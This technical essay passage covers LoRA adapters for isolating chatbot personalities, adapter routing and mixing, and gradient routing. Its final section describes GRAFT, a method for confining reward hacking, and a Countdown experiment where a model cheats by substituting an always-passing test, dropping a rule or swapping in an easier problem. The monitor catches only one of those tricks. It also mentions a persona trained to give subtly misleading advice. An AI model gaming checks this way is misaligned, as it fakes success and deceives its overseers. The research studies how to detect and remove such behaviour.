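Here γ is a constant, which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* sets to 32/*r*. Training changes *A* and *B* but not *W*. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers and *B* expands them again, so the adapter can respond to only *r* features of the input in each matrix.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% as many. For an *m* × *n* matrix, LoRA at rank *r* trains *r*(*m* + *n*) parameters instead of *mn*. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites an adapter with 37.7 million parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

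According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a popular software library, *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros by default. *BA* is then zero, so the adapter does nothing at first and training starts from the model's ordinary behaviour. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each one is multiplied by the other.

### What switching the adapter off guarantees

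If training changed only *A* and *B*, every layer computes *y* = *Wx* when the adapter is switched off, as it did before training. For any given input, the model then assigns the same probabilities to replies as it did before, whatever the reward was and however long the training lasted. If OpenAI had trained Nerdy this way, a reward that favoured goblins could not have changed the default character through the model's parameters.

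Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *Split Personality Training*. They trained an "honest persona" in an adapter to review the main model's replies. They point out that training the persona cannot, by construction, affect the main model while the adapter is off. They could therefore make the reviewer as suspicious as they liked without making the main model worse.

PPR doesn't guarantee this, and the toy model suggests that it protects less well under prompts that partly match the personality's. With the adapter off, there is no *c* for a prompt to match, so a long, joking conversation can't bring out part of what the adapter learned, and no wording can trigger conditional misalignment that exists only in the adapter.

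Using LoRA protects the other personalities only if each adapter is switched off when its personality isn't selected. Goblins could spread in Zhao and colleagues' LoRA experiments because the adapter stayed on under every prompt.

The guarantee also depends on the software settings. Hugging Face's library can be set to train bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its output) or entire extra modules alongside *A* and *B*. According to the documentation of MindNLP, another library, disabling the adapter does not restore the base model's output if the biases have changed. Two ways of initialising an adapter, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, alter *W* itself before training. A developer can check for these problems by running a few hundred prompts with the adapter off and comparing the output probabilities with those from before training. They should be identical apart from rounding.

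Separate adapters also isolate improvements. If training a personality also makes the model better at coding, only that personality's users benefit. A developer would therefore want to train general skills into the base model first and use the adapters only for style.

### Where the guarantee stops

Adapters don't break the feedback loop that OpenAI describes, because the base model is frozen only until the developer trains the next one. If the developer reuses replies written with an adapter on as ordinary training examples, the next model can learn the personality's habits as its default. Suppose an adapter raises the toy model's tic to 60% of a personality's replies while the default rate stays at 0.1%. Suppose also that this personality supplies 2.5% of the next model's examples, which was Nerdy's share of ChatGPT responses, and that nothing marks them as coming from a personality. A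 model that fits the examples exactly will then use the tic in 1.6% of default replies, 16 times the original rate.

Adapters do make the loop easier to break. On shared weights, the default replies may already contain the tic, so the developer has to know what to search for. With adapters, the personality's training doesn't put the tic into the default replies, so the developer can leave out every reply written with an adapter on, without knowing what the tic is.

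Merging an adapter also ends the isolation. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a developer can add *BA* to *W* permanently, which saves the extra computation at each step. This makes sense for a model with a single purpose, but in a product with several personalities it would make the merged one the default, unless the developer merged it into a separate copy of the model.

Training the base and the adapters together can also change the shared weights, because the reward for a personality can then update *W* as well as *A* and *B*. Updating the base later, on its own, doesn't train a personality into the default, but it adds the old *BA* to a *W* that the adapter was never trained with. The developer would then have to test each personality again and perhaps retrain it.

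A personality can also influence the base model's output through the conversation. If a user chats with a playful personality and then switches to the default, the earlier replies are still part of the input, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. The guarantee still holds, because it is only that the same input produces the same output. Dietz and colleagues avoid the problem by deleting the honest persona's reviews from the conversation before the main model continues. A chat assistant can't easily delete replies that the user has already read and may want to refer to.

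The server also has to apply the right adapter. If it leaves one on by mistake, a user who never chose that personality gets all of it, including any tics. If users choose personalities from a menu, this would be an ordinary software bug, and the developer could look for it in the server's logs.

Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover what happens when the right adapter is on. An adapter trained with OpenAI's faulty reward would have given Nerdy's users at least as many goblins as before. It could also have made their replies less accurate or less honest, since it can modify every layer of the model.

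### Training a character into an adapter

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues give the fullest public account of how to put a personality into an adapter. They trained 11 personas on each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most are styles, such as sarcastic, humorous, nonchalant, poetic and mathematical. Three concern values: "flourishing" is candid and puts humanity's interests first, "loving" is gentle and supportive, and "misaligned" hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

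The researchers first hand-write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The constitution for the humorous personality includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

A second model, GLM 4.5 Air, then acts as a teacher. It gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The model in training answers the same requests with no constitution. Each pair of replies becomes an example for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another:

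loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is the teacher's reply, *y*⁻ is the model's own, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy of it assign to a reply, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and would fall to 0.49 if the teacher's reply became ten times as likely and the model's own a tenth as likely. They also added a KL penalty for stability and a small term that directly rewards the teacher's replies.

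This method would be a very poor way to train one of several personalities on shared weights. The rejected replies are the model's ordinary ones, so the loss directly makes its default manner less likely, and there is no personality prompt to confine the change. That suited Maiya and colleagues, who wanted to change how the assistant behaves by default. A developer could still use the method for selectable personalities, because each adapter holds its own change and the server can switch it off.

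In the last stage, the model produces its own training data. It answers ten prompts about its character 1,000 times each, for example by writing a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. The nonchalant Llama explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, with the same persona on both sides, which are more varied than the self-descriptions. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune each model on all 12,000 texts for one pass and combine the adapters from the two training stages into one.

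Both stages used rank 64, which is more than enough for this amount of data. Thinking Machines estimates that typical text carries about one bit of information per token and cites a finding that networks can store about two bits per parameter. If the 12,000 texts averaged 2,000 tokens, they would contain about 24 million bits. A rank-64 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 175 million parameters, so it could store about 350 million bits.

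Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, concludes that training a character into a model is easy, but making data that matches the developer's intentions is hard. Attempts to enforce a personality can easily go wrong in unexpected ways. An adapter would limit who sees such a mistake, but it would not make the mistake less likely.

### How well the characters held up

Maiya and colleagues compared their trained models with putting the constitution in the system prompt and with activation steering. The trained models were the hardest to talk out of character. Steering was much better than prompting at keeping Llama and Gemma in character, but it worked poorly on Qwen.

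A second test started each conversation with an ordinary reply from the original model, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". The table gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) of a classifier trying to identify the persona from the second reply, and how often a judge model found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative's.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
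|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The advantage over prompting on Gemma is only about one standard error above 50%, so it may not be real. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher whose replies the models had learned to imitate, so it could have favoured those models in every coherence comparison. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging may introduce bias and circularity.

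The second-turn test supports the worry about switching personalities mid-chat. A single ordinary reply pulled some of the DPO-only models back towards the ordinary manner, and a playful reply might similarly make the base model more playful.

In a product, a user's instructions should sometimes override the personality. The role-play tests score a persona higher for resisting instructions, so a developer would need a separate test of whether it follows them when it should.

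Adapters can also change traits that nobody trained deliberately. Maiya and colleagues had each model choose one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, and write in that manner without naming its choice. A judge identified the trait from the reply, and 25,000 choices were used to rank the model's preferences. The constitutions describe only desired behaviour, yet training also made the models less likely to choose opposing traits. After training with the loving constitution, the average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This test could help a developer find unexpected changes in manner, though it would not detect overuse of a particular word.

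Maiya and colleagues also ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and concluded that character training does not reduce capability, except in the misaligned persona. They suspect that its lower scores are deliberate, since its constitution calls for subtly misleading advice. The TruthfulQA results, which test whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, are less reassuring.

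| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Flourishing | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Loving | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Misaligned | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.8% |

Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA under both benign personas, roughly four times the standard error of the difference, even though the flourishing persona is described as telling hard truths. Other scores rose, including a gain of more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, under the same two personas. The adapters clearly affected more than manner, and the TruthfulQA loss concerns honesty, which a personality is not supposed to change.

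### Whether adapters can learn from rewards

*Open Character Training* used preference pairs and example texts, whereas OpenAI trained Nerdy with reinforcement learning. Adapters can replace that kind of training only if they learn from rewards about as well as the full model does.

Thinking Machines found that they do, at least for maths. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems and Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, trying a range of learning rates for each method. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the results. It worked best when applied to all the layers, or at least to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. It needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

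This is because a reward carries very little information. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the reward affects an update only through one number, the reply's advantage. If a reply can only be right or wrong, its reward provides about one bit. One of the maths runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 replies each, which provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

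A personality grader would make little difference here, because a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. The character training in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a reinforcement learning stage that trains a rank-32 adapter on gpt-oss-20b, partly on questions about a constitution. That stage runs for 60 steps with up to 58 prompts per step and 16 replies per prompt, or about 56,000 replies in all. Even at 3.3 bits each, they would supply only about 185,000 bits. A small adapter has room for that much information, but training may still not find the right values for it.

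Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA variant with only 13 trainable numbers. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on grade-school maths from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same size reached only 83%. They note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case the reward mostly brought out an existing skill. An adapter that works this way would suit personalities well, since a chat model can usually write playfully already.

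Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 40.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |
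| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% |

On these figures, LoRA learned nothing at rank 1 and achieved less than half the gain from full fine-tuning at rank 32. But Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and the other rates they tried for LoRA were lower. If LoRA needs a rate ten times as high, as Thinking Machines found, they undertrained it. Morris and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each adapter size, which may be why their much smaller adapters did so well. Rank 16 also beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, which suggests small differences in the table are partly noise.

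A higher rank is not always safer. *Structure Over Scale* reports that when LoRA's rank passed a threshold in GRPO training, performance collapsed and did not recover. But the rank-128 adapter in *SRPO* (2026) reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems. So a developer would have to test a few ranks as well as a few learning rates.

Maths rewards are exact, whereas a personality's reward is usually a judge's opinion. The closest comparison is *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, with language models scoring the answers against a list of criteria. With a single judge, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored about the same on a health benchmark (0.295 and 0.296, up from 0.266 before training). A better reward, using two judges and a filter for replies they disagreed about, raised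 full fine-tuning to 0.330 but left LoRA at 0.295.

LoRA's answers in the single-judge comparison were also less than half as long as full fine-tuning's, with the same score. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the fully fine-tuned model had learned to pad them, much as ChatGPT learned to mention goblins. LoRA may pad less because it changes the model less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that its total weight change in reinforcement learning was about a seventh of that from full fine-tuning. It would be unwise to count on LoRA to limit other tics, since a smaller update could just as easily learn less of the personality. A direct penalty on length worked slightly better than LoRA, with a score of 0.314.

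### Adapters in use

Common server software can already keep many adapters in memory and process requests for different adapters in the same batch. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) trains four independent adapters on one frozen model, one each for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough replies. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) lists several role-playing systems based on LoRA, including Neeko, which switches between adapters for different characters, and HyCoRA, which generates an adapter from a numerical description of a character.

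OpenAI does not mention adapters in its account of the Nerdy personality. It probably did not isolate the training in one, because it found that goblin mentions rose during training in samples without the Nerdy prompt. The reward could not have caused that rise if it had changed only an adapter that was off in those samples.

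## Choosing the adapter for each request

When each personality has its own adapter, the server needs a rule for choosing which one to use. It can follow the user's choice from a menu, or run a classifier that infers from the request which style the user wants. It can also mix several adapters using learned weights, for a whole request or for each token separately.

When users choose a personality from a menu, the server needs no classifier and only has to look up the adapter for that setting. A classifier will sometimes pick the wrong adapter. If the system mixes adapters, a reply contains some of what several of them learned, even when the system has correctly identified the personality the user wants.

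An adapter that is off can't affect a reply, so if adapters aren't mixed, leakage depends on how often the wrong one is on. Suppose the toy model's tic appears in 60% of replies with a certain adapter on and in 0.1% of replies from the base model. If a classifier switches that adapter on for 5% of requests from people who wanted no personality, the tic appears in 3.1% of their replies. That is nearly as bad as the 3.7% from ordinary fine-tuning on shared weights in the earlier example. To keep the rate below 0.2%, the classifier could make this mistake only about once in 600 such requests.

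### Learning styles from written feedback

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, by Shen, Xia and colleagues, describes PLF, a complete system of this kind. Two of its adapters control voice (warm and impersonal) and two control depth (concise and thorough), all on a frozen Qwen3-4B model. A second version, for tutoring, has two adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, one for explaining the material and one for asking the student questions.

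Each adapter learns in four steps:

1. The adapter answers a request without seeing any description of its persona.
2. A larger model, the critic, compares the answer with a one-sentence description of the persona. It writes down what to change and what to keep, and states whether the answer needs changes at all.
3. If the answer needs no changes, a feedback gate excludes it from training.
4. Otherwise, a frozen copy of the base model acts as the teacher. With the description and the feedback in its prompt, it gives its own probabilities for each next token of the answer, and training moves the adapter towards them.

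In the tutoring version, a simulated student's next message replaces the critic's feedback. The loss for adapter *k* is

loss = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *g*ᵢ × Σₜ KL[π₀(· | *q*ᵢ, persona, feedbackᵢ, earlier tokens) ‖ πₖ(· | *q*ᵢ, earlier tokens)]

*q*ᵢ is a request, *g*ᵢ is 0 if the answer passed and 1 if it failed, *N* is the total number of tokens across the batch's answers, π₀ is the frozen base model, and πₖ is the same model with the adapter on. The earlier tokens come from the adapter's own answer.

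As with supervised examples, training stops pushing the adapter to use a word more once it uses the word as often as the teacher would. A critic that favoured mentions of goblins could still increase them, because its feedback goes into the teacher's prompt.

The gate is a further safeguard against exaggeration. GRPO can make a large update from a trivial difference between two good replies, whereas PLF makes no update from a reply that is already warm enough. The gated version beat an ungated one on preference fit in 60.9% of comparisons. The gain was clear for requests where the only preference was for a warm or an impersonal reply (about 66% each), but absent where it was for a concise or a thorough one (48% and 45%). Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

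After training the adapters, Shen and colleagues froze them and trained a small classifier, the router, on the base model's activations. It gives each persona a score *s* between 0 and 1. The selection rule, applied separately to voice and depth, is

*k*ₐ = whichever persona on axis *a* has the higher score

selected personas = every *k*ₐ with *s*(*k*ₐ) > 0.5

The rule can therefore never select both warm and impersonal. If no score passes 0.5, the base model answers with every adapter off.

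### Combining two styles

If the router selects one persona, its adapter runs alone at full strength. If it selects two, such as warm and concise, PLF adds up all four adapters with these weights:

weight of the selected persona = 1/4 + λ/2

weight of its opposite = 1/4 − λ/2

Each axis has its own λ, which the developer sets in advance. For a warm and concise reply, both λs are 1, so the mixture contains 0.75 of the warm adapter, 0.75 of the concise one, and −0.25 of each of their opposites, impersonal and thorough. The negative weights push the reply away from those two traits.

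For pairs that include thorough, the λ for voice is only 0.25, so a user who wants a warm and thorough reply gets 0.375 of the warm adapter and 0.125 of the impersonal one. If the impersonal adapter had learned the 60% tic, and its effect on the log-odds shrank in proportion to its weight, the tic would appear in 0.25% of these warm replies instead of 0.1%. Effects in real networks don't scale so neatly, but the example shows how mixing can make a habit more common in replies to people who asked for the opposite style. A developer would have to test the mixtures as well as the individual adapters.

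The table shows how often a judge model preferred the mixture to either of the requested adapters alone, with ties counted as half. It covers only requests that the router classified correctly.

| Requested pair | Against the voice adapter | Against the depth adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

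Mixing worked best for warm and concise, and made little difference for impersonal and concise, perhaps because impersonal replies are usually short. The choice of weights matters a lot. Adding the two requested adapters won 39% of comparisons against the base model with both descriptions in its prompt, averaging them won 50%, and using the signed weights won 70%. The 70% figure is probably too high, because half of the 100 requests in this comparison were also used to choose λ.

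### Inferred choice against a known preference

On 499 test requests, PLF won 61.7% of the time against persona prompting, which used the same router but put the selected descriptions in the base model's prompt. This comparison isolates the benefit of the trained adapters, because both systems made the same routing mistakes. PLF also won 59.6% of the time against adapters trained without the critic's feedback, and about 74% against the plain base model. Three people judged 96 of the comparisons with persona prompting and gave PLF a lower win rate of 56.3% (43 wins, 31 losses and 22 ties, counting each tie as half a win). Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

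The router selected exactly the right personas for 222 of the 247 requests that expressed two preferences (90%), and for 204 of the 252 that expressed one (81%). Single preferences may be harder because the router also has to detect that the user expressed no preference on the other axis. The requests were fairly easy because Shen and colleagues had reworded each to include a preference, as in "Keep it friendly and short, please!" The router's training and test sets contained no neutral requests, so these results don't cover users who want no personality at all, who matter most for leakage.

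The tutoring experiment shows that inferring a user's preference can work less well than using a known one. For simulated students who liked direct explanations, PLF won only 44.4% of the time against leaving the explaining adapter on, so letting them choose that adapter from a menu would have given them better lessons. For students who liked questions, the result was about even (49.0%).

A router can, however, respond when someone's preference changes. In another test, each student switched preference once during an eight-turn lesson, without announcing it. The router chose the adapter that suited the new preference at the first opportunity in 39.8% of lessons and never chose it in 33.8%, although some switches came so late that it had only one chance.

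With PLF, the share of student replies without a complaint fell from 84.9% before the switch to 62.5% at the switch, then recovered to 74.3% on the next turn. The base model, which has no router, recovered almost as much, from 64.1% to 73.7%, presumably because any model can read a complaint and respond to it. Shen and colleagues nevertheless present PLF's recovery as evidence that the router adapts. Three or more turns after the switch, PLF and the base model were level at about 70%. Most of PLF's advantage over the whole lesson (76.7% against 73.0%) came before the switch.

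PLF had little effect on general ability. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and by at most 0.3 points on tests of maths and general knowledge. With the tutoring model, it fell by 1.5 points on IFEval and by at most 0.5 on the other tests. None of these changes was statistically significant. The tutoring results are a better measure of the adapters' effect, because the tutoring router always switches an adapter on, while the Qwen3-4B router can fall back to the base model.

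All these experiments measure preference fit and capability, not leakage.

### When a personality should stay off

A personality the user chose may still be unsuitable for some requests. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested prompts that tell a model it is an expert, such as a mathematician or a professional writer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a persona of a few words, and to 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. However, a detailed "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%.

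On open-ended questions, expert personas raised scores for writing, science and extracting information, but lowered them for coding and slightly for maths. These differences are much less certain than the MMLU result, which rests on 14,042 questions. Each category had only ten questions, and the largest change, 0.65 on a scale of 1 to 10, was about the size of the statistical error in some categories.

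MMLU may still exaggerate the harm. With expert prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Losing some knowledge would not by itself push accuracy below chance, so the prompt probably also interfered with the scoring method, which is based on the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D.

Hu and colleagues respond to these mixed effects with a gated adapter called PRISM, which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of user preferences that supplied Shen and colleagues' requests. The base model writes questions for 12 personas, answers each with and without the persona, and judges which answer is better twice, reversing their order the second time. If the persona's answer wins both times, the adapter trains on it without the persona's prompt. A small classifier, the gate, learns to predict which questions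 benefit from a persona, and the base model answers the rest.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of harmful requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, compared with 67.4% when a similar adapter was always on. The average score on open-ended questions rose slightly, from 7.56 to 7.76. The gate's final accuracy on its training data was only 68.8%, compared with 53% for always choosing the base model.

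This design doesn't separate personalities, because all 12 personas share one adapter and the gate can only switch it on or off. The gate would be more useful with a menu. The user would choose a personality, and the gate would switch that personality's adapter on or off for each request. ChatGPT already does something similar when it drafts an email according to the user's instructions instead of the selected personality. A gate error could leave the chosen personality out of a joke or add it to a tax calculation, but it couldn't give the user a personality they hadn't chosen.

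### Choosing an adapter for every token

A request can need several skills at once, such as maths and programming. Shah and Wagle (2026), in *MoLora*, therefore let the router choose again at every token. For a token with activation *x*, the change to a layer's output is

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*B*ⱼ*A*ⱼ*x*, where *w* = softmax(the *k* highest router scores)

The sum covers only the *k* adapters with those scores, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each token uses one adapter at full strength when *k* = 1, and a weighted mix of *k* adapters when *k* is higher.

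Shah and Wagle trained four reasoning adapters separately for Qwen3-1.7B. With the router, the model beat Qwen3-8B, which is 4.7 times larger, on all four reasoning tests. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, the router sent 98.8% of creative-writing tokens to the creative adapter, and did about as well with code, maths and technical text.

These experiments tested skills, which a few tokens sent to the wrong adapter probably harm little. But a personality's tic may be only a token or two long. If 1.2% of tokens go to the wrong adapter, a 300-token reply contains three or four of them. Suppose that adapter would put a tic in 60% of its own replies, and the tic is equally likely at every token. The tic would then appear in a little over 1% of the other personality's replies, about 12 times its rate in the base model. The misrouted tokens can also change the manner of the tokens that follow.

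*MoLoRA* also adds a load-balancing loss, which encourages the router to use all the adapters equally:

*K* × Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*p*ⱼ

Here *K* is the number of adapters, *f*ⱼ is the share of tokens for which adapter *j* has the highest score, and *p*ⱼ is its average probability. With four adapters, the loss is 1 if each gets a quarter of the tokens and 4 if one gets them all. Minimizing this loss keeps every skill in use, but it makes no sense for personalities, because users should decide how often each one is used. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, and a balanced router would have used it far more.

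### Experts that several personalities share

A menu doesn't guarantee separate adapters either. In a system that Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *P-Tailor*, first described and later published as *P-React* (2025), the user selects one of ten traits, such as high extraversion or low agreeableness. Learned weights then mix 16 small LoRA adapters, called experts, to produce it. Each trait *i* has a vector *p*ᵢ, and a matrix *G* turns it into the weights:

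ω*ᵢ* = softmax(*p*ᵢ*G*)

In early experiments, the router gave different traits similar weights. Dan and colleagues therefore added a specialization loss, which is the sum of the overlaps between every two different traits:

*L*ₛ = Σ |ω*ᵢ* · ω*ⱼ*| over all *i* ≠ *j*

With two experts, two traits that each have weights of (0.5, 0.5) overlap by 0.5. If the weights are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the overlap is 0.18. Training minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus 0.1 times *L*ₛ. After this training, each trait tended to have one main expert, with smaller contributions from the others.

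Dan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, and subtracted the average score for low traits from the average for high ones. The full system scored 3.72, compared with 3.55 without the specialization loss and 3.28 with a separate adapter for each trait. They attribute the advantage of mixing to knowledge that the traits share. This is plausible because each separate adapter trained on only about 1,040 conversations, a tenth of the data. But the same sharing can also spread faults from one trait to another.

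More recent work also adjusts the mixture to the situation. The system in *Trait Activation in Silicon* (2026) has adapters for both directions of each trait and varies their strength accordingly. This can make a character more believable, but the same menu choice no longer always produces the same combination of adapters.

### Training the router and the experts together

Dan and colleagues train the trait vectors, the router and the experts at the same time. If a developer used rewards to train selectable personalities this way, a reward for one personality could change the others in two ways.

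The first is through the experts. Suppose the log-odds of a tic under personality *i* are *b* plus the sum of each expert's contribution multiplied by its weight in ω*ᵢ*. Training under personality 1 then moves each expert in proportion to its weight there. With weights (0.9, 0.1) for personality 1 and (0.1, 0.9) for personality 2, the changes in log-odds are in the ratio

ω₁ · ω₁ : ω₁ · ω₂ = 0.82 : 0.18

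Personality 2 therefore gets 22% of the change, although none of the training used its prompt. If the tic rises from 0.1% to 60% under personality 1, it rises to about 0.5% under personality 2. If both personalities had the same weights, it would rise to 60% under both. The specialization loss was meant to make the traits more distinct, but it also penalises the overlap that causes this spread. It can't remove the overlap completely, because a softmax never gives an expert a weight of zero.

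The second way is through the router. In this design, every personality's weights come from the same matrix *G*. If a reward under one personality changes *G*, the others can get a different mixture of experts, even if the experts haven't changed.

Joint training can change the other personalities but not the default character, as long as the base model stays frozen and answers default requests with the experts off.

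Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Mixer*, recognise the danger to the experts and add a penalty to prevent what they call contamination of expert knowledge:

β × Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖²

Here θᵢ⁽⁰⁾ are an expert's parameters before joint training, θᵢ are its current parameters, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large changes to the parameters but allows small ones. It doesn't measure changes in behaviour, so a small parameter change could still spread a rare word.

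PLF prevents this kind of contamination altogether by freezing the experts and training only the router. The router learns from labelled preferences, so no personality's reward can change it. *LoRA-Mixer* describes a way to train several experts together on labelled data, by sending every token of an example to the expert for that label. For selectable personalities, the label would be the menu setting, so each example would update only its own personality's adapter. This is a simple form of gradient routing.

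## Directing training updates to chosen parameters

Gradient routing lets a developer choose which parameters each training example may change. The example passes through the model in the normal way, and training works out how each parameter should move. A mask then scales those movements:

change in θⱼ = −η × Σᵢ *m*ᵢⱼ × ∂*L*ᵢ/∂θⱼ

θⱼ is a parameter, η is the learning rate, *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*, and *m*ᵢⱼ is the mask. If every *m*ᵢⱼ is 1, this is ordinary training. If *m*ᵢⱼ is 0, example *i* can't change θⱼ, even if θⱼ contributed to the reply.

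In the toy model, the mask on *b* would be 0 for a personality's examples and 1 for all others. The personality's reward could then change only *c*, while general training continued to improve *b*. The developer assigns parameters to the two roles before training starts.

### Where the method came from

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter language model and restricted the updates from predicting the word "California" to the weights that feed a single number in its activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted the updates for those words.

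They call this effect absorption. Training on the masked examples creates useful features in the chosen region, and those features then help with related examples that have no mask. The rest of the network then has less error to learn from, so it doesn't learn the same features again.

Absorption makes the method useful when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, directed what it learned about forests into extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting the neurons removed more knowledge of forests than retraining without the labelled stories did. The model also became worse at other stories.

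The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in a five-by-five grid where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. The reward function could identify which one the agent had reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid ghosts when the reward function could identify them and to seek nearby ones when it couldn't. With gradient routing, the researchers trained a separate module for each destination and afterwards used only the diamond module. When the reward function could identify the destination 5% of the time, this worked about as well as other methods did at 30%.

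Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in two ways. They masked the parameter updates directly, instead of masking signals passing backwards through the activations, and they trained the rest of the model with the special region switched off. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less of the confined knowledge into the rest of the model.

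### How GRAFT works

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward hacking in language models. A monitor can flag replies that cheat, but it misses some kinds of cheating, and penalising the flagged replies can teach the model to cheat in those ways instead. The paper's method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the flags only to decide which parameters to update.

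The developer freezes the original model and adds two groups of neurons to every layer, the RETAIN adapter for wanted behaviour and the FORGET adapter for unwanted behaviour. Neither has any effect at first. Each round of training has five steps:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes replies in the target environment, where cheating is possible, and the usual reward scores them.
2. The monitor flags the replies in which it detects cheating, without changing their scores.
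3. Unflagged replies update both adapters.
4. Flagged replies update only the FORGET adapter, at double strength.
5. With only the RETAIN adapter on, the model writes replies in an anchor environment, a similar task that offers no way to cheat. These replies update only the RETAIN adapter.

When training ends, the developer deletes the FORGET adapter.

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. Without it, training would reinforce undetected cheating more strongly than detected cheating. For example, if an unflagged reply raises the log-odds of some behaviour by 0.1 through each of two adapters, the total increase is 0.2. A flagged reply acts through only one adapter, so its update must be twice as strong to have the same effect.

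GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose four of eight replies cheat, get flagged and score 1, while the other four are honest and score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average of all eight is 0.75, so the honest replies would have advantages of 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75, and the RETAIN adapter would mostly learn what not to write. GRAFT instead compares replies with the average of the unflagged ones, 0.5, so the honest replies' advantages add up to zero.

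Without the anchor environment, the RETAIN adapter would never work alone during training and could come to depend on the adapter that the developer plans to delete.

### Cheating at Countdown

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model received an unfinished solution and a test to check it, and returned both. It earned full reward if its solution passed the test it returned. It could therefore cheat by substituting a test that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first trick. After some fine-tuning to make the experiment more consistent, the model started out cheating in 4.7% of replies.

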